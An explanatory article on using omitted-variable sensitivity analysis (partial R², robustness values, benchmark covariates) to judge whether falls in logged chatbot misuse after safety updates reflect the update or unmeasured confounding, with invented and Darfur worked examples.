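# Can sensitivity analysis bound unmeasured confounding in estimates of what an AI safety update did to misuse?

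## What does a fall in logged misuse after a safety update tell us?

Companies that run AI chatbots change them often, sometimes to reduce misuse. For example, a developer might retrain the model to refuse more harmful requests or put a stricter filter in front of it. Such a change to a deployed model or its safeguards is an *update*. The developer also logs what people type and what the model replies, so it can count harmful conversations before and after the update. If the count per 100,000 conversations drops by half, the natural conclusion is that the update halved misuse.

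When logged misuse falls after a safety update, the update may be the cause, but other things change over the same weeks. New users sign up, students go on holiday, and a trick for getting round the model's refusals spreads or dies out. Any of these can change the count, and the developer will have measured only some of them.

Researchers face the same problem whenever they estimate an effect without an experiment. One response is *sensitivity analysis*, in which they work out how large an unmeasured influence would have to be to overturn the result, then argue about whether one that large is plausible. In *Making sense of sensitivity*, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) trace the idea to 1959 and give the version for regression models, *omitted-variable* sensitivity analysis. Applying it to a safety update requires being clear about what the logs measure and which effect the developer wants to estimate.

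### From logs to a misuse rate

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from OpenAI's logs, drawn from four releases of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team excluded temporary chats, employee traffic, enterprise accounts, traffic from outside software and every conversation with a file attached. A person with something to hide can presumably stay out of this sample by opening a temporary chat.

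The *misuse rate* is the share of logged conversations or answers that a fixed classifier flags as misuse. Williams and colleagues used another language model as the classifier. It read the last reply in each conversation and judged, under written instructions, whether the reply fell into a given category of bad behaviour. For help with violent crime, they measured 35.2 flagged replies per 100,000 under GPT-5 and 19.7 under its successor, GPT-5.1. For hateful content, the rate rose from 11.4 to 38.0.

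The definition includes the word "fixed" because a change in the classifier's instructions can change the rate on its own. Anthropic has its Claude models read samples of conversations and answer set questions about each. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question forces Claude to name a problem in every conversation, the results will overstate how often things go wrong.

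There is also the matter of what gets counted. OpenAI's two categories for wrongdoing cover replies in which the model complies with a request, so a harmful request that the model refuses does not enter the rate at all. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by contrast, describes operations in which people "tried to use Claude for malicious activity", whether or not they got what they wanted. The two quantities fit together simply:

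answered harmful requests = attempts × share of attempts that the model answers

Suppose users make 200 harmful requests per 100,000 conversations and the model answers 30 percent of them, so the rate of answered requests is 60 per 100,000. If refusal training cuts the share answered to 15 percent, that rate falls to 30 while attempts stay at 200. Attempts may fall later if users who keep getting refused give up or leave, but that effect is slower and less certain. A sharp drop in attempts in the same week as a refusal update would therefore be a reason to suspect another cause. If a developer publishes only the answered rate, readers can't tell whether attempts or the share answered changed.

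### The effect the developer wants

The causal effect of an update is the misuse rate with the update minus the rate that the same users would have produced in the same weeks without it. Nobody observes the second rate, because those weeks happened only once. Write Y₁ for the rate with the update and Y₀ for the rate without it. The comparison that the logs allow then splits into two parts:

Y₁(after) − Y₀(before) = [Y₁(after) − Y₀(after)] + [Y₀(after) − Y₀(before)]

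The first bracket is the effect. The second is the change that would have come anyway. The logs give only the sum.

It helps to define the first bracket strictly. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) is about political scientists who use chatbots in experiments, but its distinctions also apply here. Fresh and Shin call the rules that govern the AI's side of a conversation, including its instructions and fine-tuning, a *policy*. The policy and the user together produce the conversation. In their example, a researcher assigns a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot, and the therapist calms the exchange while the troll escalates it.

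A safety update replaces one policy with another, and its effect includes how users respond, such as by rewording a refused request. Comparing users who ran into refusals with users who did not is the wrong way to measure this effect, because the two groups asked for different things to begin with.

### How a useless update can look effective

A hypothetical chatbot has two kinds of user: tinkerers, who like to test its limits, and ordinary users. The classifier flags 200 of every 100,000 conversations with tinkerers and 20 of every 100,000 with ordinary users. The developer ships an update that has no effect. In the same month, an advertising campaign brings in many ordinary users.

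| | Conversations before | Flagged before | Conversations after | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkerers | 100,000 | 200 | 100,000 | 200 |
| Everyone else | 100,000 | 20 | 300,000 | 60 |
| All users | 200,000 | 220 | 400,000 | 260 |
| Rate per 100,000 | | 110 | | 65 |

The misuse rate falls by 41 percent even though no individual behaves differently, the model answers the same way as before, and the number of flagged conversations rises. The cause is a *composition shift*, a change over time in who uses the system or what they use it for.

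Suppose instead that the users stay the same, but 40 of the 110 flagged conversations per 100,000 before the update relied on a prompt copied from a web forum. The forum closes in the week the update ships, and the rate drops to 70. The closure is a *confounder*, a factor related both to exposure to the update and to misuse, which distorts the estimated effect. The kind of user was also a confounder in the first example. A developer may well have a record of what sort of accounts it serves, but it is much less likely to have one of what happened on a forum.

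Changes in who uses a model, and for what, can be large in real logs. The March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) compared use of the Claude.ai website in November 2025 and February 2026. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of conversations and personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent, partly because students in some countries were on holiday and partly because new sign-ups brought in more casual users. The February sample coincided with the release of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, so a comparison of misuse between the two samples would have combined any effect of the new model with the effect of these changes in use.

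The mix of use also changes within a week. Anthropic (2026), in the June edition, put personal use at about 35 percent on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends, so an extra weekend in the "after" window is enough to bias a short comparison.

This matters more when the flagged behaviour is concentrated in some uses, as it sometimes clearly is. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found them much more common in personal areas such as relationships. In conversations on which users had left feedback, the rate appeared to rise from late 2024 to late 2025, particularly after May 2025, about when Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out. The researchers did not attribute the rise to either model. They noted that the people who leave feedback may have changed, and that users may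 have come to trust AI more. A fall after a release could also have causes other than the new model, though the developer has less incentive to look for them.

Williams and colleagues found that the misbehaviour rate for the median category varied more within the life of a single release than it changed between releases, but the categories with the largest movements changed more between releases. A large fall is therefore harder to attribute to ordinary drift than a small one, though OpenAI also adjusted its models' standing instructions between releases, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

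Knowing the exact date of a change does not establish its cause. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) tracked reviewers' scores for an AI agent around each new version and recorded a rise of 4.7 percentage points in critical failures at one release. Either a new fault in that version or a defect in the recordings that spoiled the scores could still explain the rise.

### Regression adjustment and partial R²

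If the invented developer had recorded the kind of user, it could have caught its error by comparing like with like. Tinkerers had a rate of 200 before and 200 after, everyone else 20 and 20, so the estimated effect is zero. *Regression adjustment* does this for many measured variables (covariates) at once. The analyst fits

Y = τD + Xβ + error

where Y is the outcome, here whether the classifier flags a conversation, D is 1 if the conversation took place under the update and 0 otherwise, and X holds the covariates. The coefficient τ is the difference that goes with the update among conversations with the same values of X, provided that the linear form fits. There is an equivalent recipe which makes the later steps easier to follow. Remove from Y everything that X predicts, remove from D everything that X predicts, and see how the two remainders move together. The variance of a remainder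 is its *residual variance*.

*Partial R²* is the share of that remainder that one more variable explains. Suppose daily misuse rates have a variance of 100, and the update, the day of the week and the mix of countries together explain 60 of it. Adding the share of new accounts on each day reduces the unexplained variance from 40 to 30. That variable explains 10 of the remaining 40, so its partial R² with the outcome is 0.25, while ordinary R² rises only from 0.60 to 0.70. Partial R² is more useful here because an omitted variable biases the estimate only through the part of it that the covariates don't already capture.

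The same calculation works with exposure to the update instead of the outcome. In the table above, half of the tinkerers' conversations and three quarters of everyone else's come after the update. The kind of user explains 6.25 percent of the variance in exposure, a partial R² of 0.0625. An omitted variable with a partial R² this small produced the whole 41 percent fall.

Anthropic's March report contains a regression of this kind on real logs, though on a different question. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. When Anthropic compared only users with the same narrowly defined task, the gap shrank to about 3 points. Controlling for the model, type of use and country as well raised it to about 4. So adding controls can move an estimate in either direction, and an estimate that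 has stopped changing much may still be missing a confounder. Anthropic left open whether experience makes people better at using Claude or whether early adopters were more capable from the start.

The sensitivity analysis starts from that remaining doubt. Call the missing variable Z. In *sensemakr*, a guide to software for the method, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett compare the regression the analyst ran with the one the analyst wishes to have run, which includes Z. Given Z's partial R² with the update and its partial R² with the outcome, the analyst can use quantities from the first regression to calculate how far apart the two estimates of τ can be, without observing Z. The analyst must separately defend the assumption that the regression with Z would recover the causal effect.

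### A before-and-after claim from OpenAI

Developers publish falls of this kind. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes a claim of the same form, though about users in distress rather than misuse. After changing ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, OpenAI estimated that replies which fell short of its guidelines became 65 percent less frequent both in difficult conversations about mental health and in conversations about self-harm and suicide. They became about 80 percent less frequent where users showed signs of emotional reliance on the chatbot. The estimates refer to "recent production traffic", meaning real use, and the baseline is the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on 15 August.

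OpenAI does not say whether it matched the users or the prompts in the two periods. Besides updating the model, the company had widened access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and begun to send sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. For self-harm, it credits the fall to both "additional safeguards and the improved model". The mental-health figure is a rate among difficult conversations, so an influx of users without such troubles would not dilute it the way it did in the invented example. The rate could still fall if the difficult conversations in October were easier than those in August.

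OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a second comparison, of how the August and October versions did on the same sets of test prompts. On mental health prompts, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3 to 92.6 percent, so failures fell by about nine tenths. On prompts that express an intent to self-harm, it rose from 87.4 to 93.3 percent, so failures fell by a little under half. A change in the user base cannot explain these gains, so they are good evidence that the model itself improved.

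These tests don't measure how much the model improved in real use. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, and states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. This selection also somewhat exaggerates the new model's improvement, since almost any different model will do better on prompts chosen because its predecessor failed on them.

So the 65 percent fall is probably part effect and part drift, but the published figures are not enough to separate the two. Omitted-variable sensitivity analysis seems well suited to this problem. Searches turned up no published study that applies it to an AI developer's safety update, although the method is well established elsewhere. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of open problems in causal inference, lists it among the main approaches to unmeasured confounding. *Using large language models for sensitivity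 analysis in causal inference* (2026) also connects AI with sensitivity analysis, but it tests whether chatbots can carry out such analyses for medical researchers.

*The Language of Approval* (2025), the closest related study, is about online posts. It estimates which features of a post's language win approval from other users, then adds increasingly strong simulated confounders until each effect loses statistical significance. For most features, this took a confounder with a partial R² above 0.13, while the strongest measured confounder reached 0.12. The effect of toxic language lost significance with a simulated confounder whose partial R² was 0.02.

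## How strong must an unmeasured factor be to erase the estimated effect?

The study of online posts relied on simulated confounders. In a linear regression, the analyst can instead calculate the bias from any omitted variable with an exact formula. The formula requires only the regression output and two numbers that describe the omitted variable.

The best-known early calculation of this kind was about smoking. In the 1950s, Ronald Fisher and other statisticians suggested that some trait, such as a gene, might both lead people to smoke and give them lung cancer. As *Challenges in Statistics* recounts, Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that such a gene could explain the link only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which most experts found implausible. The E-value, a modern measure for risk ratios, descends from this argument. Imbens's *Sensitivity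 to Exogeneity Assumptions in Program Evaluation* (2003) introduced the partial R² scale for a confounder's strength, but the analyst had to assume a distribution for the confounder and a model of who gets treated. Cinelli and Hazlett kept the scale and removed both assumptions by using the textbook algebra of omitted variables.

### Impact times imbalance

The analyst would like to run the regression

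Y = τD + Xβ + γZ + error

but has no data on Z, and so runs the restricted regression

Y = τ_res D + Xβ_res + error

The bias is τ_res − τ. To find it, remove from Y, D and Z everything that the covariates X predict, and call the remainders Y′, D′ and Z′. The coefficient on D in the restricted regression is then the slope of Y′ on D′:

τ_res = cov(D′, Y′) / var(D′)

The full regression implies that Y′ = τD′ + γZ′ + error, with an error that is uncorrelated with D′. Putting this into the line above gives

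τ_res = τ + γ · cov(D′, Z′) / var(D′) = τ + γδ

So the bias is γδ, where γ is the difference in misuse between conversations that differ by one unit of Z but match on the update and the covariates. The term δ is the difference in Z between conversations under the update and conversations before it, with the covariates held equal. Cinelli and Hazlett call the product the confounder's "impact times its imbalance". The impact, γ, need not be causal, since Z may only be a proxy for something else that raises misuse.

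We can check this with the invented chatbot from the previous section. Let Z be 1 for a tinkerer and 0 for anyone else. Tinkerers have 180 more flagged conversations per 100,000 than other users, and their share of conversations falls from 50 to 25 percent. The bias is 180 × (−0.25) = −45 per 100,000, which equals the fall from 110 to 65 that appeared to come from the update, which had no effect.

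This form works well when Z has natural units, but it is awkward for something like users' skill at getting around refusals, which has none. If the analyst doubles every skill score, the impact halves and the imbalance doubles, so it makes little sense to ask whether an impact of a given size is plausible. It is also unclear how to describe several confounders acting together in this form.

### The same bias in partial R²

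Cinelli and Hazlett get rid of the units by writing each slope as a correlation times a ratio of standard deviations. With Y″ and Z″ for what remains of Y and Z after removing both X and D,

δ = corr(D′, Z′) · sd(Z′) / sd(D′)

γ = corr(Y″, Z″) · sd(Y″) / sd(Z″)

When the analyst multiplies the two, Z's scale appears only in the ratio sd(Z′)/sd(Z″), where it cancels. That ratio depends on how much of Z the update accounts for, and equals 1/√(1 − R²_{D~Z|X}). The squared correlations are partial R² values, so

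|bias| = √( R²_{Y~Z|D,X} · R²_{D~Z|X} / (1 − R²_{D~Z|X}) ) · sd(Y″) / sd(D′)

R²_{Y~Z|D,X} is the confounder's partial R² with the outcome, controlling for the update and the covariates. R²_{D~Z|X} is its partial R² with the update, controlling for the covariates. The two standard deviations are computed from the data.

Both parameters run from 0 to 1, but they affect the bias differently. The outcome's partial R² enters the formula directly, so it contributes at most 1. The update's partial R² enters as R²/(1 − R²), the square of *Cohen's f*, which has no upper limit. It is 1 when the partial R² is 0.5, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. An analyst who knows nothing about what drives misuse can therefore set the outcome's partial R² to 1 and still get a finite bias, as long as the update's partial R² is below 1. The bias becomes unbounded as the update's partial R² approaches 1, and a forum that closes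 in the same week as the update comes close to that case.

Hosman, Hansen and Holland (2010), in *The Sensitivity of Linear Regression Coefficients' Confidence Limits*, had already pointed out this asymmetry. They studied whether a heart-monitoring procedure lengthened the hospital stays of 5,735 critically ill patients, and dropped measured variables one at a time to see how far the estimate moved. A measure of oxygen in the blood was the variable most closely tied to who had the procedure, strongly enough to cause a bias of up to 15.3 standard errors. But a confounder must also predict the outcome to cause much bias, and this one explained only 0.07 percent of the remaining variance in length of stay, so dropping it moved the estimate by 0.4 of a standard error. An order not to resuscitate was much less closely tied to the procedure but explained 3.3 percent of that variance, and dropping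 it moved the estimate by 1.2 standard errors.

### Two summary values

The analyst now wants to know when the bias is as large as the estimate itself. The relevant quantity is Cohen's f for the update and the outcome, which any regression table supplies:

f = |t| / √df

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error and df, the degrees of freedom, is the number of observations minus the number of fitted coefficients. A confounder that pulls in the right direction reduces the estimate to zero when

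R²_{Y~Z|D,X} · R²_{D~Z|X} / (1 − R²_{D~Z|X}) = f²

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation. The *robustness value* is the solution in which the two partial R² values are equal. Calling both of them RV gives RV² / (1 − RV) = f², a quadratic equation whose positive root is

RV = ½ ( √(f⁴ + 4f²) − f² )

A confounder can erase the estimate if both of its partial R² values are at or above the robustness value (RV), and it cannot if both are below. If only one is below, the analyst has to go back to the equation. In the invented chatbot example, the RV is 0.75 percent. The kind of user explains 6.25 percent of the variance in exposure but only about 0.08 percent of the variance in flagged conversations, yet it created the whole apparent effect. An analyst therefore can't dismiss a confounder just because one of its partial R² values is below the RV.

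The *extreme-scenario value* rests on a more pessimistic assumption, that the confounder explains all the remaining variance in the outcome. The equation becomes R²_{D~Z|X} / (1 − R²_{D~Z|X}) = f², and its solution, f² / (1 + f²), is the partial R² of the update with the outcome. To erase the estimated effect, such a confounder needs to explain only as much of the remaining variance in exposure as the update explains of the remaining variance in misuse.

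An estimate can also lose statistical significance well before it reaches zero. To allow for this, the analyst subtracts a margin from f before calculating the robustness value:

f_α = f − t* / √(df − 1)

where t* is the critical t-value, about 1.96 for a 5 percent test in a large sample. If the result is negative, the estimate was not significant to begin with and the robustness value is zero. The guide by Cinelli and colleagues gives a separate formula for unusually strong estimates, where this shortcut breaks down. The calculation takes into account that adding Z would change the standard error as well as the estimate: the standard error shrinks to the extent that Z explains the outcome, and grows to the extent that Z overlaps with the treatment.

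### A worked case from Darfur

Cinelli and Hazlett demonstrate the method on a study of violence in Darfur, in western Sudan, where government aircraft and an allied militia attacked villages in 2003 and 2004. The study uses a 2009 survey of refugees in eastern Chad to examine whether people who were injured in an attack became more or less willing to make peace. The regression includes 1,276 people who were in their villages at the time of the attacks, and controls for village, gender, age, occupation, household size and past voting.

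Injured people scored 0.097 higher on an index of support for peace that runs from 0 to 1. The standard error is 0.023 and the t-value 4.18. There are 783 degrees of freedom, because the regression fits a separate coefficient for almost every village. The rest is arithmetic:

f = 4.18 / √783 = 0.1495, so f² = 0.0224

RV = ½ ( √(0.0005 + 0.0894) − 0.0224 ) = 0.139

extreme-scenario value = 0.0224 / 1.0224 = 0.022

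A confounder that explains 13.9 percent of the remaining variance in both injury and attitudes (the robustness value) would erase the estimate. If the confounder only has to make the estimate lose significance at the 5 percent level, f falls to 0.079 and the robustness value to 7.6 percent. A confounder that explained all the remaining variance in attitudes would need to explain 2.2 percent of the remaining variance in injury to erase the estimate.

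It is hard to tell whether 13.9 percent is a lot, so it can help to return to a specific confounder in its own units. Bombs may have hit the centre of a village more often than its edge, and people in the centre may have held different views. If injured people were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, then to account for the whole estimate, living there would have to be associated with a score about 0.4 higher, which is a very large difference between neighbours in a small village.

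The robustness value and the extreme-scenario value are two points on a longer curve. These are some of the pairs that would reduce the Darfur estimate to exactly zero:

| Confounder's partial R² with injury | Partial R² with attitudes needed to erase the estimate |
|---|---|
| 2.2% | 100% |
| 5% | 42% |
| 13.9% | 13.9% |
| 30% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 2.2% |

A *contour plot* shows this curve and others like it. The horizontal axis is the confounder's partial R² with the treatment, and the vertical axis is its partial R² with the outcome. Each line joins pairs of values that give the same adjusted estimate. The original estimate of 0.097 is in the bottom left corner, where there is no confounding, and the adjusted estimate falls toward the top and right. At 5 percent on both axes it is 0.064. The line for zero crosses the diagonal at the robustness value and meets the top edge of the full plot at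 the extreme-scenario value. A reader can judge a suspected confounder by checking which side of the zero line it falls on.

Such plots normally assume that the confounder exaggerates the effect. If the confounder instead shrank the estimate, the true effect would be larger than estimated. Analysts can also draw the lines for t-values, where the relevant boundary is about 1.96.

A confounder may matter even if it doesn't reduce the estimate to zero. A developer that has announced a 65 percent fall in misuse might care whether confounding could account for half of it. To check this, the analyst multiplies f by one half before calculating the robustness value. In the Darfur study the result is 7.2 percent, so a confounder about half as strong as the one that erases the estimate would be enough to halve it.

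### Why millions of conversations do not help

AI developers have very large logs, and with enough conversations almost any change in the misuse rate becomes statistically significant. But a large sample doesn't protect against confounding because, as Cinelli and colleagues note, the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size while the bias stays the same.

Cinelli and Hazlett use a t-value of 200 to show that the share of variance a t-value represents depends on the degrees of freedom. With 100 degrees of freedom, it corresponds to a partial R² of 0.9975, or nearly all the remaining variance. With 10 million, it corresponds to less than 0.5 percent. They use the example to criticise Hosman and colleagues for measuring a confounder's link to the treatment by its t-value, but the same arithmetic applies to the link between an update and misuse. An update with a t-value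 of 200 in a log of 10 million conversations would have a robustness value of about 6 percent. The Darfur estimate has a robustness value more than twice as high, although its t-value is only 4.18.

The update to the invented chatbot has no effect on misuse. Yet across 600,000 conversations, its apparent effect has a t-value of about 5.8, which by the usual standards is overwhelming evidence of a real effect.

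When an update reaches all users on the same date, every conversation on a given day has the same value of D. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (Strezhnev, 2026) shows that the standard summary values then understate robustness. A factor that is the same for everyone on a given day cannot explain why the classifier flags one conversation that day and not another, yet the extreme scenario assumes it explains all such differences. The correction divides f by η, where η² is the share of the remaining outcome variance that lies between groups. Strezhnev applies it to a study of how rising sea levels in a county affect residents' views on climate policy, where only 32 percent of the remaining variance was between counties. The correction raised the robustness value from 7.4 to 12.7 percent and the extreme-scenario value from 0.59 to 1.83 percent.

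For misuse logs the correction could be far larger, since nearly all the variation is between conversations on the same day. If 1 percent of the variation lay between days, f would rise tenfold. This would make the estimate look more robust, but the confounder would also look stronger on the daily scale. A forum closure that explains 0.1 percent of the variance across conversations would explain 10 percent of the variance in daily rates. The bias in the estimate is the same on either scale, but the analyst must use the same scale to calculate the robustness value and to judge the confounder.

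### Several confounders at once

So far Z has been a single variable, but new users, school holidays and a forum closure could all confound a developer's estimate at once. The formula also covers a group of confounders, and if anything, it overstates their combined bias.

Suppose the analyst could measure every confounder, include them all in the regression, and then add them up, weighting each by its coefficient. Leaving out this weighted sum would cause the same bias as leaving out the whole group. The sum explains as much of the outcome as the group does, because its weights are the ones that best predict the outcome. Those weights are generally not the ones that best predict exposure to the update, so the sum explains at most as much of the exposure as the group does. Entering the group's full partial R² values into the formula therefore gives a bias at least as large as the true one.

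The same argument covers non-linear confounding, because the group of omitted variables can include the square of a confounder or its product with a covariate. It can also include the square of a measured covariate that the analyst wrongly entered only as a linear term. In the Darfur example, the group could be wealth, political attitudes and living in the village centre, along with every interaction among them.

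Because the robustness value applies to all the omitted factors together, the analyst has to judge how much they could jointly explain, which may be far more than any one of them explains alone. Even if a developer checks a list of possible confounders and finds each one weaker than the robustness value, together they could still erase the estimated effect.

The formula also applies only to the coefficient in a linear regression, which may summarise the effect poorly if the effect is not linear. Later work has loosened this restriction. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) extends both summary values to weighted regressions, and *Long Story Short* (2021) extends the approach to models fitted by machine learning. In one of its examples, which estimates how demand responds to price, the robustness values at the 5 percent level were about 2 percent with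 a partly linear model and about 1 percent with a more flexible one.

### No pass mark

Cinelli and Hazlett decline to set a threshold, such as 10 percent, above which a robustness value would make an estimate safe, and they argue that no single threshold could make sense for all studies. A robustness value of 15 percent offers little reassurance if the regression has few controls and nobody understands what determined who got the treatment, because the researcher has no grounds for ruling out a confounder that strong. The same value could be persuasive if the researcher knows how the treatment came about and has measured nearly everything that influenced it. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) likewise treats both summary values as descriptive statistics that give the least confounding someone must assume to reject the result.

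A critic who points out that users may have changed must also explain how the change could be strong enough to matter. The defence in the Darfur study is that the bombing was too crude to single out individuals within a village and that the militia knew little about the people it attacked. The militia did target women for sexual violence, however, so Cinelli and colleagues use gender as the benchmark for anything they failed to measure.

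## How can measured covariates bound the unmeasured one?

An analyst who has calculated a robustness value of 6 percent knows how strong a confounder must be to erase the estimate, but not whether such a confounder exists. Few people could say whether users' skill at getting around refusals explains 1 percent or 10 percent of the remaining variance in misuse.

Comparisons with a measured covariate are often easier. A developer's safety staff may be confident that this skill predicts misuse less well than an account's record of past violations does, and they can measure from the logs how well that record predicts it. Cinelli and Hazlett work out how much bias is possible if a claim like this is true. The measured variable used for the comparison is the *benchmark covariate*, written Xj.

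### Turning a comparison into a bound

Let X−j stand for all the measured covariates except Xj. The analyst's claim then consists of two ratios:

k_D = R²_{D~Z|X−j} / R²_{D~Xj|X−j}

k_Y = R²_{Y~Z|D,X−j} / R²_{Y~Xj|D,X−j}

k_D is the ratio of Z's strength to Xj's as a predictor of exposure to the update, and k_Y is the same ratio for misuse. The analyst can estimate Xj's strength from the logs, but has to choose the ratios from knowledge of the system. Someone who thinks exposure would be harder to predict without Xj than without Z is claiming k_D is below 1.

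The bounds assume that Z is uncorrelated with the measured covariates. If the confounder is correlated with them, Z stands for only the part of it that they don't predict. For skill at evading refusals, this is the skill that account age, country and past violations don't predict. The bias formula still holds, but the analyst has to compare this remainder with the benchmark, which is harder than comparing skill as a whole.

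The bound for exposure follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that Xj explains 20 percent of the variance in exposure that the other covariates leave over, and that Z is equally strong. Once Xj is in the regression, 80 percent remains, and Z's 20 percent is a quarter of that. In general,

R²_{D~Z|X} = k_D · f²_{D~Xj|X−j}

where f² is R²/(1−R²), as before. The data can rule out some values of k_D. If the benchmark explains half the variance, only half is left for the confounder, so k_D cannot exceed 1.

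The bound for the outcome is more complicated, because k_Y compares Z and Xj with the update held fixed. Suppose a developer sends an update first to new accounts and to paying accounts, and that the two traits are unrelated among users as a whole. Any old account that has the update must then be a paying one, so among accounts with the update the two traits are correlated. Statisticians call a variable that two others both influence a *collider*, and holding a collider fixed creates a correlation between its causes. In the same way, a regression that controls for the update can make Z and Xj correlated even if they are independent, and the coefficient on Xj then picks up part of Z's influence. The bound allows for this with a multiplier, λ:

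R²_{Y~Z|D,X} ≤ λ² · f²_{Y~Xj|D,X−j}

λ = ( √k_Y + f_k · f_{D~Xj|X−j} ) / √( 1 − f_k² · f²_{D~Xj|X−j} )

f_k² = k_D R²_{D~Xj|X−j} / ( 1 − k_D R²_{D~Xj|X−j} )

This is Strezhnev's notation; Cinelli and Hazlett call the multiplier η. λ² equals k_Y when the benchmark is unrelated to exposure, and it grows as their relationship gets stronger. The analyst puts the two resulting partial R² values into the bias formula to get the adjusted estimate. The bound is tight, meaning that some confounder of the stated strength would reach it.

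### Why the shortcut fails

Many researchers, including Imbens in 2003 and Hosman and colleagues in 2010, have skipped the algebra and treated Xj's own partial R² values as those of an equally strong confounder. Cinelli and Hazlett call this informal benchmarking, and they use a simulation to show that it can mislead even an analyst who is right about how strong the confounder is.

In the simulation, the treatment D has no effect on the outcome Y. D and Y are each the sum of X, Z and their own independent noise, and X, Z and the noise terms all have a variance of 1. X and Z are uncorrelated and contribute equally to D and to Y, so k_D and k_Y are both 1. The analyst observes X but not Z, and a regression that controls only for X gives D a coefficient of 0.5.

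| | Partial R² with D | Partial R² with Y | Estimate that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for Z | | | 0.5 |
| Informal benchmark | 33% | 10% | 0.31 |
| Formal bound | 50% | 33% | 0 |

Z is just like X and accounts for the entire effect, although the informal benchmark suggests that such a confounder would account for less than half of it.

The formulas show where the shortcut goes wrong. X explains a third of the variance in D, so f² is (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5, which is the correct partial R² for Z with D. For the outcome, λ is 1.5/√0.75, so λ² is 3. X's partial R² with the outcome is 10 percent, which gives an f² of 0.111, so Z's partial R² with the outcome is three times that, or 0.333.

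The 10 percent figure is so low because of the collider. Among observations with the same D, a high X tends to go with a low Z, so a regression that omits Z understates the importance of X. The coefficient of X is 0.5 in that regression, but Cinelli and colleagues show that it rises to 1 when the regression includes Z.

The error is largest when the benchmark is closely linked to the treatment or when the analyst considers a confounder several times as strong.

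A measure of relative strength can also be misleading. Emily Oster's coefficient of proportional selection, which economists use for the same purpose, is supposed to compare how strongly unmeasured and measured variables influence who gets the treatment. But Cinelli and Hazlett show that it also depends on how the variables relate to the outcome. In one of their examples, the confounder explains only a quarter as much variance as the measured covariate, yet the coefficient is 1, which users read as equal strength. Keeping k_D and k_Y separate avoids this problem.

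### Gender as the benchmark in Darfur

The Darfur study uses gender as its benchmark, which the attackers could see and are known to have acted on. A confounder as strong as gender would have a partial R² of about 1 percent with injury and 12 percent with attitudes to peace. Both are below the robustness value of 13.9 percent, so such a confounder could not reduce the estimate to zero. The table also includes confounders two and three times as strong.

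| Confounder's strength relative to gender | Partial R² with injury | Partial R² with attitudes | Adjusted estimate | t-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confounder | | | 0.097 | 4.2 |
| Equal | 0.9% | 12% | 0.08 | 3.4 |
| Twice | 1.8% | 25% | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| Three times | 2.7% | 37% | 0.03 | 1.6 |

The estimate stays positive throughout, but it loses statistical significance if the confounder is three times as strong as gender. Even a confounder that explained all the remaining variance in attitudes would have to be more than twice as strongly linked to injury as gender is to reduce the estimate to zero.

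How reassuring this is depends on what one believes determined who was hurt. Gender explains less than 1 percent of the variance in who was hurt, so a confounder three times as strong would still have only a weak relationship with it. A reader who suspects that wealth or location within the village mattered much more can reject the comparison without disputing the arithmetic.

An analyst can also benchmark against a group of covariates by using the group's joint partial R² in the same formulas. Cinelli and colleagues prove that this still gives a valid, though conservative, bound. When they combine gender with past voting, the adjusted estimates barely change, at 0.073, 0.049 and 0.024 for confounders one, two and three times as strong as the pair.

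By contrast, a confounder a tenth as strong as the full set of village indicators would cut the estimate to 0.02, and one a fifth as strong would turn it negative, at −0.068. Cinelli and colleagues reply that village was by far the most important confounder, and that it is hard to imagine a confounder within villages even a fraction as strong.

Another reason to discount the village benchmark is that it consists of 485 indicator variables fitted to only 1,276 people. We would expect that many columns of random numbers to explain about 38 percent of the remaining variance. Country indicators would not have this problem in a log of a million conversations, but they could if the analyst worked with a few dozen daily averages.

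### Which covariates in usage logs could serve?

Knowing how the developer released a safety update serves the same purpose as knowing how the attacks happened. If some accounts received the update before others, the variables that set the order, such as country, subscription or product, are natural benchmarks for exposure. The analyst can use the release plan to argue that nothing outside it affected exposure as much. If everyone received the update on the same day, the date alone determines exposure, and a covariate predicts exposure only to the extent that the mix of conversations differed before and after the update.

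This makes *past violations* a less useful benchmark than they seem. They are probably among the best predictors of misuse, but they may barely predict exposure. Suppose accounts with a violation on record produce 2.0 percent of conversations before the update and 2.1 percent after it. If the two periods are equally large, the record explains about 0.001 percent of the variance in exposure, and a confounder a hundred times as strong would explain only 0.1 percent. The estimate would then look very safe from confounding, but the closure of a web forum in release week could easily predict exposure far better.

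Cinelli and Hazlett allow different benchmarks for the confounder's association with misuse and its association with exposure to the update, so the analyst could use past violations for misuse and whichever covariate shifted most for exposure. The count should include only violations from before the first period, because the update affects how many violations an account collects after it.

*Account age* is a better candidate for the exposure side, because a surge in sign-ups is one of the most common ways a user base changes. To use it, the analyst must argue that no unmeasured change in who was using the system was larger than the change in the share of newcomers. The analyst must use the account's age at the time of the conversation rather than its sign-up date, because accounts opened after the release have no earlier conversations, so the date would predict their exposure perfectly.

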